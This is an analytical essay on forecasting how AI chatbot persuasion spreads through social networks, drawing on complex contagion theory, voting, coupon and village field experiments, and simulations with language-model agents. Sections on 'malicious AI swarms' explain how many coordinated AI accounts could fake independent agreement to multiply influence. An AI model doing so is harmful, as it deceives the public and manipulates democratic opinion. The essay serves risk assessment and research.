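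The formula for random networks doesn't contain $p_2$. If society were a random network and a message started with a handful of people, a test that measured $p_1$ would provide the number that determines whether the message spreads widely. But in real networks, a person's friends often know one another, so that person may hear the message from several of them. And if a chatbot convinces many people directly, many others will have two convinced friends regardless of the network's shape. The dispute over long ties is about how often people hear from several sources, so resolving it wouldn't help a forecaster predict how people respond when they do.

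Suppose everyone has 12 contacts and a chatbot convinces 3 per cent of adults, scattered at random. About 5 per cent of people then have at least two convinced contacts. If the chatbot convinces 6 per cent, the figure rises to 16 per cent. Doubling the direct effect more than triples the number of people who could get reinforcement from at least two contacts, so a small trial of a persuasive chatbot could badly underestimate the spillover from a national launch.

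A chatbot's influence also depends on whom it convinces. In *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025) found that complex contagions often travel between two groups in only one direction, even when every friendship is mutual. Suppose Ann and Ben belong to one group and both know Carl, their only contact in another. If people need two sources before they adopt a behaviour, Ann and Ben can together convince Carl, but Carl alone can't convince either of them. In the simulations, behaviours that needed more reinforcement tended to flow from the edge of a network towards its best-connected members. Converting a few well-connected people might therefore achieve less than a model of simple contagion predicts.

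### Whether a chatbot counts as a source

In complex contagion models, a source is a person who has visibly adopted something. A private conversation with a chatbot introduces an argument without showing the user that anyone they know agrees with it, so it might count as one source or none.

Whether a chatbot counts as a source can make a very large difference. Suppose someone discusses message B with a chatbot and then hears it from one friend. If the chatbot counts, the friend is the second source and has a 40 per cent chance of convincing them. Together, the chatbot and the friend convince 41 per cent of people. If the chatbot can persuade people but doesn't count towards reinforcement, the friend has only the 2 per cent chance of a first source, and together they convince 4 per cent. A persuasion test would find an effect of 2 per cent in both cases, because it ends before the friend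 speaks.

Centola and Macy's four reasons suggest that whether a chatbot counts as a source depends on the behaviour. If a person mainly wants confirmation that a claim is true, a chatbot that supplies evidence could plausibly count. But it can't join a strike, so it doesn't make striking safer. It also can't show that a view is respectable among the person's friends. Someone who wants a quarter of their 12 friends to agree before speaking up still needs three of them, however good the chatbot's argument is. The excitement of a crowd is also hard to reproduce in a private chat.

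Granovetter allowed sources to have different weights, for example by counting a friend as two strangers. In his example, a person will join a riot once half the crowd has joined. Only 48 of the 100 people in the crowd are rioting, but they include 15 of the person's 20 friends there. Counting friends twice raises the perceived share to 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so the person joins. A chatbot might similarly count as half a friend, or as more than one for people who trust it greatly, but a standard persuasion test does not measure that weight.

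Chatbots can also create sources indirectly. If the same assistant privately convinces two of someone's friends, that person hears the claim from two people who seem to have reached it independently. Both friends sincerely believe it, and they may not mention the assistant. Centola and Macy's reason for trusting several people is that they are unlikely to have all invented the same story. That reason fails here because both friends got the claim from one system. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because so many people ask the same few models similar questions.

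### Private beliefs and public stances

Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Complex Contagions*, expect people to need reinforcement from several sources before they adopt anything costly, difficult or unfamiliar. One reliable source is enough for a football score, which is none of these. Joining a strike alone is costly, so people need reinforcement from others. Factual beliefs will therefore often spread through a single source and public stances through several, but there are exceptions. Centola and Macy observe that people may not believe gossip until independent sources confirm it, and the same is presumably true of a surprising claim about a politician.

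Uncertainty can make the same choice depend more on what other people do. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, gave 399 people a choice between a sure 100 points and drawing a ball from an urn, which paid 300 points if the ball was blue. Participants stated what they would do if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers chose to draw. When they could see that 90 per cent of the balls were blue, those willing to draw at all needed an average of 0.3 peers to do so first. When the researchers hid the colours of half the balls, the average rose to 1.6. The share of all participants who needed at most one peer to draw first fell from 83 to 36 per cent.

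Participants also looked to peers whose choices revealed nothing about the odds. When every ball was visible but only half were blue, those willing to draw still needed an average of 1.8 peers. Some may have wanted company in taking a risk. The questions may also have encouraged this pattern, since they listed the number of peers in increasing order.

A chatbot that explains a policy well may thus reduce the number of friends a person needs to hear from, even if the chatbot doesn't count as one of them. This would help most where people hesitate because they are unsure of the facts, but would do little for someone who already agrees and fears what the neighbours will think.

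The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues fit this distinction, since chatbots that promoted a theory raised belief in it much more clearly than willingness to share it. Participants may have found the argument convincing but wanted to see others endorse the theory before sharing it. The experiments didn't vary how many others endorsed it, so fear of being wrong in public would explain the result equally well.

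People don't always need others to join them before they act on a view, though. In the petition experiments, one private conversation was enough to make people more likely to sign. Signing takes a minute and carries little risk for most people. The effort and risk of acting alone may matter more than whether the act is public. That would also fit Bak-Coleman and colleagues' view that people need fewer sources to repost a claim than to believe it.

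For an easy, low-risk act such as signing a petition, a forecaster can reasonably start from the effect of one conversation and adjust it for reach and uptake. But a private conversation could have almost no effect on whether someone joins an illegal strike or openly breaks with their party until enough of their friends have done so, and a much larger effect afterwards.

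## Diffusion experiments on real networks

Complex contagion theory predicts that a second friend can persuade someone the first friend didn't, but theory can't show how often this happens or how many people change their minds because a friend did. Researchers have measured both on social networks, mostly by randomly choosing who gets a message and then observing what the recipients' contacts do. The effect on contacts ranged from zero to several times the effect on the recipients themselves.

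### Why watching friends is not enough

Friends tend to behave alike. *Yahtzee*, a paper that matched Facebook users to public voting records, gives two possible reasons why friends' turnout is correlated. People may influence each other, or they may choose friends who were already about as interested in politics as they are, a tendency sociologists call homophily.

Homophily alone can produce a sizeable correlation between friends' opinions. In a hypothetical town, 40 per cent of the younger half and 10 per cent of the older half support a new tax, and everyone's friends come from their own half. On average, 34 per cent of a supporter's friends support the tax, compared with 22 per cent of an opponent's friends, even though nobody has influenced anyone.

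Friends also see the same news and advertisements, and may ask the same chatbot. If the chatbot turns one friend against the tax in March and the other in April, an observer could easily conclude that the first persuaded the second. Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2015) warn that observational methods can greatly overestimate influence between friends, or detect it where none exists.

*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (Kozitsin and Proskurnikov, 2026) examined how about 290,000 users of VKontakte, a Russian social network, liked 308 local news posts. People were more likely to like a post if friends of their friends had liked it, even when none of their own friends had. Influence might have travelled two steps through the network, or the platform might have shown popular posts to more people. Even with this much data, the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations,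 because they couldn't see what appeared in anyone's feed.

An experiment can separate the influence of friends from the effects of their similarity and of other things they have seen by randomly choosing which of a person's friends get a message. Because the choice is unrelated to those other factors, if people whose friends got the message behave differently from people whose friends didn't, the message is the cause.

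### Facebook's election messages

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, about 60 million adults who opened Facebook saw a message urging them to vote. It linked to information about polling places, had an "I Voted" button, and showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. For *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond, Fariss and colleagues randomly assigned about 611,000 other users to see the message without the faces and about 613,000 to see no message. They checked the public voting records of 6.3 million users.

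Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with faces than among people who saw no message. The estimated effect of the message without faces was zero, although the margin of error was more than half a percentage point.

To measure spillover, Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people who did not. They defined close friends as those who interacted most on Facebook, which gave the average user about ten. Each close friend who saw the message with faces raised a person's chance of voting by 0.22 percentage points. The other 139 or so friends had no detectable effect on voting, although they slightly affected whether people clicked the "I Voted" button.

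Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends, or 4.7 indirect votes for each direct one. A persuasion test would have missed the indirect votes because it doesn't follow participants' friends. It would also have missed the direct effect of 0.39 points, because even with 77,000 participants, as many as in the *Levers* experiments, split into two groups, its margin of error on turnout would have been about 0.7 points.

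A message could affect friends more than the people who saw it, likely in part because people can influence others even when their own behaviour doesn't change. Someone who was going to vote anyway adds nothing to the direct effect but can still click the button or mention the election at dinner. Similarly, someone who already agreed with a chatbot would show no change in a persuasion test, but might leave the conversation with better arguments to use on friends.

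The figure of 4.7 is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the direct effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, which alone would allow a ratio from about 2.5 to more than 30. The total also depends on an extrapolation. Because 98 per cent of users got the message with faces, the experiment mostly compared people whose close friends all received it with people who had one close friend who did not. Multiplying that difference by the number of close friends assumes that each friend adds the same amount, which complex contagion theory gives reason to doubt.

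Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and matched about 15 million users to voting records (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). The message directly raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44), and each close friend assigned the message added 0.10. People had about five close friends each, so there were roughly two indirect votes for each direct one. The researchers estimate that the experiment produced 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 indirect ones.

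The ratio could have fallen without friends becoming less influential. Jones and colleagues used a stricter definition of a close friend, which halved the number counted, and campaigns compete harder for voters' attention in presidential years. The two ratios are also compatible given their margins of error. But a forecaster who assumed the first ratio still held in 2012 would have predicted more than twice as many indirect votes as Jones and colleagues estimated.

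### One invitation on two kinds of network

The Facebook experiments used people's existing friendships, whereas Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, built the networks and placed people in them at random. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants couldn't contact their buddies but received an email whenever one of them registered for a new health forum. Nobody outside the experiment knew about the forum, so these emails were the only encouragement to join.

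Half the networks were clustered, so a person's buddies tended to be buddies with each other. The other half had the same number of links per person, but Centola had rewired the links at random. He ran six pairs of networks, each with between 98 and 144 people, and started each network with a single seed. After three weeks, an average of 54 per cent of people had registered in the clustered networks, compared with 38 per cent in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

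One seed led to roughly 70 registrations in a clustered network and 50 in a random one. A one-on-one test of the email invitation would have given the same result for both, because the invitation and the participants were equivalent across the two kinds of network.

People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after only one, and a third email increased the likelihood further, but by less. However, each buddy who registered triggered exactly one email, so a second buddy's registration always came with a second reminder. The experiment therefore can't show whether people responded to another person's endorsement or just to being asked again.

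Reinforcement may also have made people more committed. Fewer than 15 per cent of those who registered after one email returned to the forum, compared with more than 30 per cent after two and 40 per cent after three. If several sources make a change last longer, a view that friends also endorse might fade more slowly than one acquired only from a chatbot. But Centola didn't randomly assign how many emails someone received before registering, and people who join at the first invitation may be less serious about it.

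Based on their simulations, Wan and colleagues consider Centola's result possible but not typical. Centola's anonymous buddies also didn't talk to each other as real friends do, and registering for a forum takes far less effort than starting a diet.

### Thirty-nine bots and a mobile coupon

Two later experiments tested more closely whether seeing something from a second source has more effect than seeing it again from the same source. In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) used 39 automated Twitter accounts. The bots looked human at a glance and had about 25,000 followers in total, many of whom followed several of them. They promoted eight new hashtags, including one encouraging flu vaccination and one about high-fiving a stranger, and retweeted each other so that followers would see the same hashtag from different accounts.

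The researchers compared two models of how followers decided to retweet. In the simple one, a follower sees each post with probability *q*, and each post seen has the same chance *ρ* of leading to a retweet. After *N* posts, the probability of a retweet is

$$P = 1 - (1 - \rho q)^N$$

In the complex one, the probability depends on how many different accounts, *κ*, the follower has seen using the hashtag:

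$$P(\kappa) = \rho_l + \frac{\rho_h - \rho_l}{1 + e^{-w(\kappa - \kappa_0)}}$$

This curve rises from a low probability $\rho_l$ to a high one $\rho_h$ as the number of accounts passes a threshold $\kappa_0$, and $w$ sets how sharply it rises.

The complex model fitted the data better for every value of *q* that Mønsted and colleagues tried, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The best simple model predicted too few retweets after a small number of exposures and too many after a large number. One would expect this pattern if people stop responding to an account that repeats itself.

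The researchers controlled what the bots posted, but not how many bots each person followed. People who follow back every account that follows them may also retweet more readily, which would make extra sources look more effective than they are. If extra sources do have an effect, someone who runs many accounts can create the impression of independent support, and a persuasion test with one chatbot would not measure that effect.

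*Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) reports an experiment on a mobile phone network of 48 million people. The researchers controlled the number of sources by randomly varying whether one or two of a person's friends were encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. The main analysis covers about 2.5 million people.

Only about one in nine of the encouraged friends redeemed the coupon, and those who did may have been similar to the people around them. Lee and colleagues therefore used only the part of friends' behaviour that the random encouragement had caused. Having one friend who redeemed the coupon raised a person's own chance of redeeming it within a week by 1.0 percentage point, and having two raised it by 6.0 points. Two independent chances of 1 per cent would together give

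$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^2 \approx 0.02$$

or 2 points. Two friends were therefore about three times as effective as simple contagion predicts. The margin of error on the 6.0 is about 2.4 points either way, so even the low end is well above 2.

This is the strongest evidence here for complex contagion, and the jump is larger than the reinforcement Wan and colleagues describe as usual. A test that exposed each person to one friend would have found a 1-point effect and missed the other 5 points.

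The experiment also bears on the dispute about long ties. Among people with one encouraged friend, Lee and colleagues found no detectable effect when the two had no friends in common, and a larger effect the more friends they shared. The researchers didn't randomise who shared friends with whom, so the pattern may reflect how close such friends are rather than the shape of the network. The pattern matches the finding from Facebook that only close friends affected voting.

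Comparing people whose friends had and hadn't redeemed the coupon, without using the random encouragement, gave a smaller effect. Such comparisons can thus underestimate influence between friends as well as overestimate it. A few customers also posted their codes in an online community, and four codes were redeemed 10 to 50 times as often as the rest. Each coupon had a unique code, so the researchers could remove these cases, which they might otherwise have mistaken for persuasion between friends.

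Strong reinforcement between friends doesn't always change how a whole population behaves. Lee and colleagues simulated a message with a reproduction number of 1.2 and found that moderate reinforcement left its growth curve almost the same as that of simple contagion. When few people have adopted something, hardly anyone has two friends who have, so reinforcement rarely occurs. It would matter more if a chatbot convinced many people directly, because more people would then have two friends who had adopted.

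### Choosing where to start

In Malawi, Beaman and colleagues tested whether complex contagion theory could help spread pit planting, a West African technique that can improve maize yields in dry areas. Guilbeault and colleagues, describing the 2015 version of the study, report that the researchers randomly assigned 200 villages to different methods of choosing which farmers to train. In some villages the researchers used a threshold model to choose the farmers, while in the comparison villages people with local knowledge chose them.

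After three years, the technique had not spread at all in 45 per cent of the comparison villages. Villages where the threshold model had chosen the farmers were 56 per cent more likely to take it up. A threshold model favours farmers who share contacts, because those contacts can hear about the technique from more than one person. A trial that measured only whether training persuades a farmer to dig pits would have missed this difference, because the difference depends on who else in the village is trained.

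Mapping everyone's friendships is expensive, so Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, tested a way to find well-connected people without a full map in 176 isolated villages in Honduras. The method uses the friendship paradox: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do, because popular people are friends with many others. The researchers chose households at random, asked who their friends were, and treated a randomly chosen friend of each household instead of the household itself.

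The treatment was a 22-month programme of home visits about the health of mothers and babies. Airoldi and Christakis randomly assigned each village the share of households that would receive the visits (0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100 per cent) and one of the two ways to choose those households. The study had 24,702 participants, and both treated and untreated households were surveyed two years after the first survey.

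Choosing friends for treatment meant that fewer households had to be treated to reach a given level of uptake across the village. The advantage was larger when a small or medium share of households received the programme, which makes sense because the choice of households matters less as the programme approaches everyone. Spillover reached friends of friends, and better-educated people passed on more.

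Out of 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practices, 33 showed a significant direct effect and 18 a significant spillover effect. Without a correction for testing so many outcomes, chance alone would produce about six significant results of each kind, so some of the 18 may be false positives. The other 99 outcomes showed no significant spillover, so a forecast that health advice always spreads would have been wrong or unconfirmed for them.

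Knowledge spread more readily than practices, and easy changes more readily than hard ones. So if one chatbot mainly teaches people facts and another mainly changes what they do, a persuasion test might rank the second higher, while the first has more influence on people who never used either.

Measuring how far an effect travels is hard even in a randomised trial. Xu and Forastiere (2026) show in *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* that an analysis can give biased estimates if it assumes that only direct friends affect each other when influence travels further.

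### When sharing made little difference

The most relevant evidence against large spillovers comes from an experiment on political opinions during the 2020 US election, published in 2023. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to remove all reshared posts for three months from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events as a result. But the researchers found no significant change in polarisation or in any measure of individual political attitudes.

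On Facebook, messages pass from person to person through reshared posts. If removing all these posts for three months barely changes opinions, sharing AI-written political posts may not change them much either. As in Honduras, information spread further than changes that demand more of people.

The experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect on society. It removed reshared posts from both sides, and their effects may have cancelled out, whereas a campaign using AI would push one way. Each participant's friends still saw reshared posts and could talk about them in person. The experiment therefore measured what happens when one person stops seeing reshares, which might differ from what would happen if nobody saw them. Three months may also be too short to undo opinions that formed over years.

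In the 2012 voting experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly varied not only the message at the top of the page but also whether users could see stories in their feeds about friends who had voted. Assigning a user to see these stories had no detectable effect on the user's close friends, at 0.01 points per friend. Unlike the message, the stories had no button for reporting a vote and no link to polling places, and they competed with everything else in the feed. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

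### Why no single multiplier works

The table shows why these experiments don't provide a standard spillover figure that could be multiplied by the result of a persuasion test to get the effect on society.

| Experiment | Outcome | Further people moved for each person moved directly | One source or several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook message, 2010 | Voting | About 4.7 | Not tested |
| Facebook message, 2012 | Voting | About 2 | Not tested |
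| Health forum | Registering | No direct effect measured; one seed led to about 50 or 70 registrations | Second and third emails helped |
| Twitter bots | Retweeting | Cannot be calculated | Several sources fitted better |
| Mobile coupon | Redeeming it | About 0.65 (rough estimate, first step only) | Two friends had six times the effect of one |
| Malawian villages | Pit planting | Cannot be calculated | Seeds chosen by a threshold model did better |
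| Honduran villages | Health knowledge, attitudes and practices | No single figure; spillover detected for 18 of 117 outcomes | Not tested directly |
| Removing reshared posts, 2020 | Political attitudes | No detectable effect of reshares | Not tested |

The coupon figure assumes that someone who redeems the coupon has 65 contacts, the sample average, and raises each contact's chance of redeeming it by 1 percentage point. It leaves out the extra effect of a second friend redeeming it.

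In the invented campaign used earlier, the direct effect across the population was 0.3 points. Spillover would add 1.4 points at the 2010 voting ratio, 0.6 at the 2012 ratio and 0.2 at the coupon ratio. If political opinions spread as little as the reshare experiment suggests, spillover would add almost nothing. The total could range from 0.3 to 1.7 points, and a better persuasion test would not narrow it.

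The ratio of spillover to direct effect for a weak message may also be a poor guide to the ratio for a strong one. In the petition experiments, AI raised the share of people who signed by at least 12.8 percentage points, more than 30 times the direct effect of the 2010 voting message. If the Facebook ratio applied there, each extra signer would bring in almost five others. But if much of the Facebook spillover came from people who would have voted anyway, it depended on how many people saw the message rather than on how many it persuaded to vote. Doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness might then produce no more spillover if its audience stayed the same.

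Spillover also depends on how easily a product lets people pass something on. *Creating Social Contagion Through Viral Product Design* describes a randomised experiment with 9,687 Facebook users and their 1.4 million friends. Features that automatically notified friends of a user's activity increased influence between friends by 246 per cent. A chatbot that offers to turn its argument into a post might gain influence in a similar way.

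The experiments don't give a common multiplier, but some of the differences between them are still useful for forecasting. Close friends mattered more than acquaintances for voting, and friends with many mutual contacts mattered more for the coupon. Only about 7 per cent of Facebook friendships had any detectable influence on voting in 2010. Forecasters should therefore be wary of multiplying an effect by someone's total number of online contacts.

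### How far these results apply to AI

Apart from the reshare experiment, these studies mostly measured behaviour that few people oppose, such as voting in the Facebook experiment and handwashing in Honduras. Spillover could be smaller for contested beliefs, or even negative, because someone who repeats a chatbot's case for higher taxes may meet resistance from friends who disagree.

None of these experiments used a conversational AI to persuade people. The Twitter bots came closest, but they followed simple scripts and couldn't answer questions. In the Facebook experiments, everyone who saw a given version got essentially the same short message. A chatbot adapts its argument to each user, so two friends might hear different reasons for the same conclusion. Together, the friends could then be more convincing than if they both gave the same argument, or they could have less to agree on.

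A reminder to vote is also easy to pass on in a sentence, unlike a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot, so these experiments give little idea of how much of such a conversation people would pass on to their friends.

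## Simulations of networks that contain AI agents

Placing persuasive AI agents in a whole town's social network would be expensive and hard to justify ethically, so researchers mostly use simulations. They measure how one decision-maker responds to others' views, place many such decision-makers on a network, let them interact for several rounds and count how many end up holding a given opinion. In older simulations, each simulated person's behavior followed an equation such as Granovetter's threshold rule. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a newer approach in which a language model generates each person's behavior.

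AI agents in these simulations represent either people or AIs that post or make choices on somebody's behalf. Any difference between AI and human behaviour is an error when the agent represents a person, but it is what the researchers want to study when the agent represents an AI.

### Agents that need less persuading by their friends

Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025, *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*) gave five language models two choice experiments that people recruited on Prolific had already taken. In one, 277 people chose among policies for capturing carbon dioxide from power stations. In the other, 284 chose among messaging apps. Each of the 14 questions let them pick one of three options or none, and stated what share of the participant's friends already supported each policy or used each app. The researchers told the model a real participant's age, gender,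 education and income, plus political leaning for the policy questions, and asked it to answer as that person.

From the answers they estimated each decision-maker's adoption threshold, here the share of friends who must adopt first:

$$\tau = \frac{U_0 - U_A}{\gamma}$$

$U_0$ is the value the decision-maker puts on changing nothing, $U_A$ is the value of the option's own features, and γ is the value added when support among friends rises from none to all. If $U_A$ is 1 less than $U_0$, half the friends must adopt the option before the decision-maker does when γ is 2, but only a fifth when γ is 5.

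The table shows how much friends' support counted in the policy choices, as a share of the weight given to all six attributes.

| Decision-maker | Weight on friends' support |
|---|---|
| People | 13.0 per cent |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.8 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.1 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.5 per cent |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 32.4 per cent |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.1 per cent |

GPT-5 mini responded more strongly than people did to each additional friend, but it still fits the pattern because these weights are relative and it responded even more strongly to some other attributes. All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments. Human thresholds were concentrated near 0 and 1, so many people would adopt and many others would refuse regardless of their friends. Most of the models had thresholds close to 0.

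Feng and colleagues then assigned these thresholds at random to the members of 18 real friendship networks from American schools, each with 25 to 1,877 students. They started with 1 per cent of each network as adopters and let the policy or app spread until nobody else adopted it. When GPT-3.5 agents occupied 20 per cent of the positions and the initial adopters were chosen at random, energy policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and 2.22 times as many members switched to a new app. With all five models, adoption rose further as the share of agents increased.

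The researchers call this an amplifier effect. Suppose someone has ten contacts, two of them AI agents, and will support a policy once 30 per cent of the contacts do. One human friend supports it, which isn't enough. If both AI agents adopt early because their thresholds are low, support reaches 30 per cent and the person joins, which adds to the support that others see. A persuasion test of the same model would measure how well it argues, which makes no difference in this example because nobody tries to persuade anyone.

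However, the two factors probably overstate the effect on people, because they count adoptions by the agents themselves. If half of an all-human network supports a policy, replacing a fifth of its members with agents that all support it raises support to 60 per cent, or 1.2 times the original level, without changing the mind of any remaining person. Even the factor of 2.22 could arise this way if no more than 14 per cent of the all-human network adopted the app. The human members do respond to the agents in these simulations, so some of the increase should come from the agents' influence on people, but the factors don't show how much.

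The 2025 numbers also come from GPT-3.5, the oldest model tested. GPT-5 mini's policy thresholds were closer to the human pattern, with some agents that would never adopt. This is a reason not to apply the 2025 numbers to the agents people use now, although one model on one topic doesn't establish a trend.

### Persuasion among networked language models

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in which AI agents argued with one another on five small networks. Each network had 18 to 42 accounts, with follower links copied from Twitter. The most-followed agent argued for a policy over ten rounds while the others read, replied, shared and liked. In half the simulations, another agent argued the opposite side. After each round, the researchers measured every agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

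Opinions on most topics moved towards the persuader's position when there was only one persuader. When there were two, they settled close to the position the underlying model gave when prompted outside any network. A forecaster who used these agents to represent voters in a contested campaign would therefore partly be measuring the model's political leanings.

The study also distinguished a persuader's own posts from posts in which other agents relayed its position. When two persuaders competed, reading the opponent's posts directly was associated with a total opinion shift of 0.22 to 0.32 over ten rounds. Reading relayed versions was associated with a much smaller shift of 0.015 to 0.053. With one persuader, neither kind of exposure reliably predicted how an agent's opinion would move, even though opinions moved a long way, so counting the posts agents read misses some of what changes their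 opinions.

A lone persuader won over a smaller share of agents on the densest network than on the others, but when two persuaders competed, the one arguing for the policy did better there. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density, because the researchers set each agent's starting opinion by its closeness to the persuaders.

Models differ widely in how much peer disagreement it takes to change their answers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, gave a model a yes-or-no position, told it how many of its ten peers disagreed and asked it to answer again. As disagreement increased, the chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then rising steeply. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70 per cent of peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini switched even when only a minority did. Whether the same divided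 community keeps its opinion in a simulation could therefore depend on which model is used.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found a similar curve for claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. They argue that an agent's threshold depends on how well a claim fits what the agent already believes, including its beliefs about the source. A plausible temperature needed endorsements from three of ten peers if the peers were experts, and from about nine if they were unreliable. When they told the agent to expect a heatwave or a cold snap, an ordinary temperature needed more endorsements.

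They then placed 30 agents on each of many simulated networks. A claim near the point where spread becomes possible reached an average of 67 per cent of agents on clustered networks and 43 per cent on random ones. This agrees with Centola's health forum experiment. However, the agents almost never adopted such a claim without support from peers, and those are the conditions in which Wan and colleagues expect clustering to help.

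Banerjee and Moghaddas also added agents that would never give up the belief. Once all the other agents held it too, the researchers gradually removed the added ones, and the belief survived. They conclude that a false consensus is much easier to maintain than to create. That may be true of AI agents, but it's doubtful for people. The simulated agents dropped a belief only in response to their neighbours' views, whereas people's opinions fade after a conversation even when nobody argues against them.

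The agents' instructions affected adoption even more than the claim did. Agents told to be credulous adopted a claim after one peer endorsed it, and those told to be sceptical never adopted it, however many peers endorsed it. The experimenter's wording can therefore determine whether any claim spreads.

### Many accounts with one author

In complex contagion, whether someone adopts a view depends on how many different people seem to hold it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could fake this apparent agreement. If someone runs many AI accounts that share a goal but differ in tone, readers may mistake them for separate people who have reached the same conclusion, and give their agreement more weight than it deserves. Some readers would then repeat the claim, and their friends would hear it from a real person.

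Message B from the earlier example gains most of its force from a second source. Hearing it from three accounts convinces 65 per cent of readers if they count the accounts as three people, but 6 per cent if they treat them as one source repeating itself. A persuasion test would give a result of 2 per cent in either case, because it presents the AI as a single source. It could also rank two models in the wrong order if the less eloquent one was better at passing for many different people.

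Schroeder and colleagues say this risk depends on how platforms reward coordinated posting, and they expect public scepticism and a move to smaller communities to offset some of it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, also describes the full capability as still emerging. The 2010 Facebook experiment gives another reason for doubt, because only close friends affected whether people voted, and invented accounts are strangers to most of the people who read them.

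Small experiments with people give the argument some support. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed social issues with one, three or five AI agents that agreed with one another. The content stayed the same, and only the number of agents varied. Three or five agents moved opinions more than one did. Five were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-agent group rejected the arguments and moved away from the agents' position. Each group had only about 30 people, so the comparison between three and five agents is only suggestive.

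Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put each of 127 people in a group chat with three AI agents. On questions of fact, opinions changed fastest when all three agents opposed the participant and changed least when one opposed and two agreed. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The balance of arguments varied along with the number of opposing agents, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of numbers. Some participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted suspected them of coordinating and held to their original view more firmly.

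Earlier results with robots are also mixed. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one experiment found that people did not conform to a group of robots, another found that they did, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist.

A large set of accounts usually posts more and reaches more people, which could explain its influence even if the accounts don't seem independent. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, separated the number of accounts from the amount of exposure in 448 simulations of a small social platform. Twelve AI agents each saw one hostile post per round, written either by a single account or by one of four that took turns. On an opinion scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved agents based on smaller models 0.06 further than one account did (95 per cent confidence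 interval −0.01 to 0.13), and moved agents based on larger models 0.04 less (−0.11 to 0.04).

More accounts thus gave no reliable advantage once reach was equal. But no agent saw two hostile accounts in the same round, so the test didn't measure the effect of several voices agreeing at once, which is central to the argument about swarms. The readers were also language models, and Usman and Williamson say their numbers don't predict what people would do.

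### When people and AI agents share a group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few experiments that put people and AI agents in the same groups. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game in which randomly paired players described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. Nobody was told to persuade the others. The researchers varied the share of AI agents and measured how similar the descriptions had become by the end.

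| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| 12.5 per cent | 8 per cent higher |
| 33.3 per cent | 23 per cent lower |
| 50 per cent | 14.5 per cent lower |
| 75 per cent | 0.725 |

A few agents adapted to the people and helped them agree. When agents made up three quarters of the group, the people adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, although they were less happy with the result. At shares in between, neither side fully adapted. Each share seems to have been tested in only one group, but similarity was also low in two more groups with one third agents and different instructions. A forecaster who measured the effect of a few agents and extrapolated linearly would have got the direction wrong.

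Participants were less willing to adopt a description if they thought its author was an AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale after adjusting for how similar the descriptions were. Feng's simulations leave out this effect because they count every adopting neighbour equally. The effect reversed at the 75 per cent share, but that group contained only six people. Describing a shape also involves no loyalties or prior convictions, so the effect could be quite different for an account that argues about immigration.

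### How well simulated people match real ones

The most direct check is *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six language models then each simulated every participant from that person's starting opinion, demographics and personality.

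Five of the six models showed no significant bias in the average final opinion. But their errors about individuals were large, averaging 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most of them produced too few extreme views. When they also had to predict the starting opinions, all six got the final ones wrong. This is a serious problem for simulations with many rounds, because small errors in one round carry over into the starting opinions for the next. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift.

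The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were also had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings (between −0.04 and 0.02). Simulated people may therefore be no help in ranking messages, even when their average change is about right.

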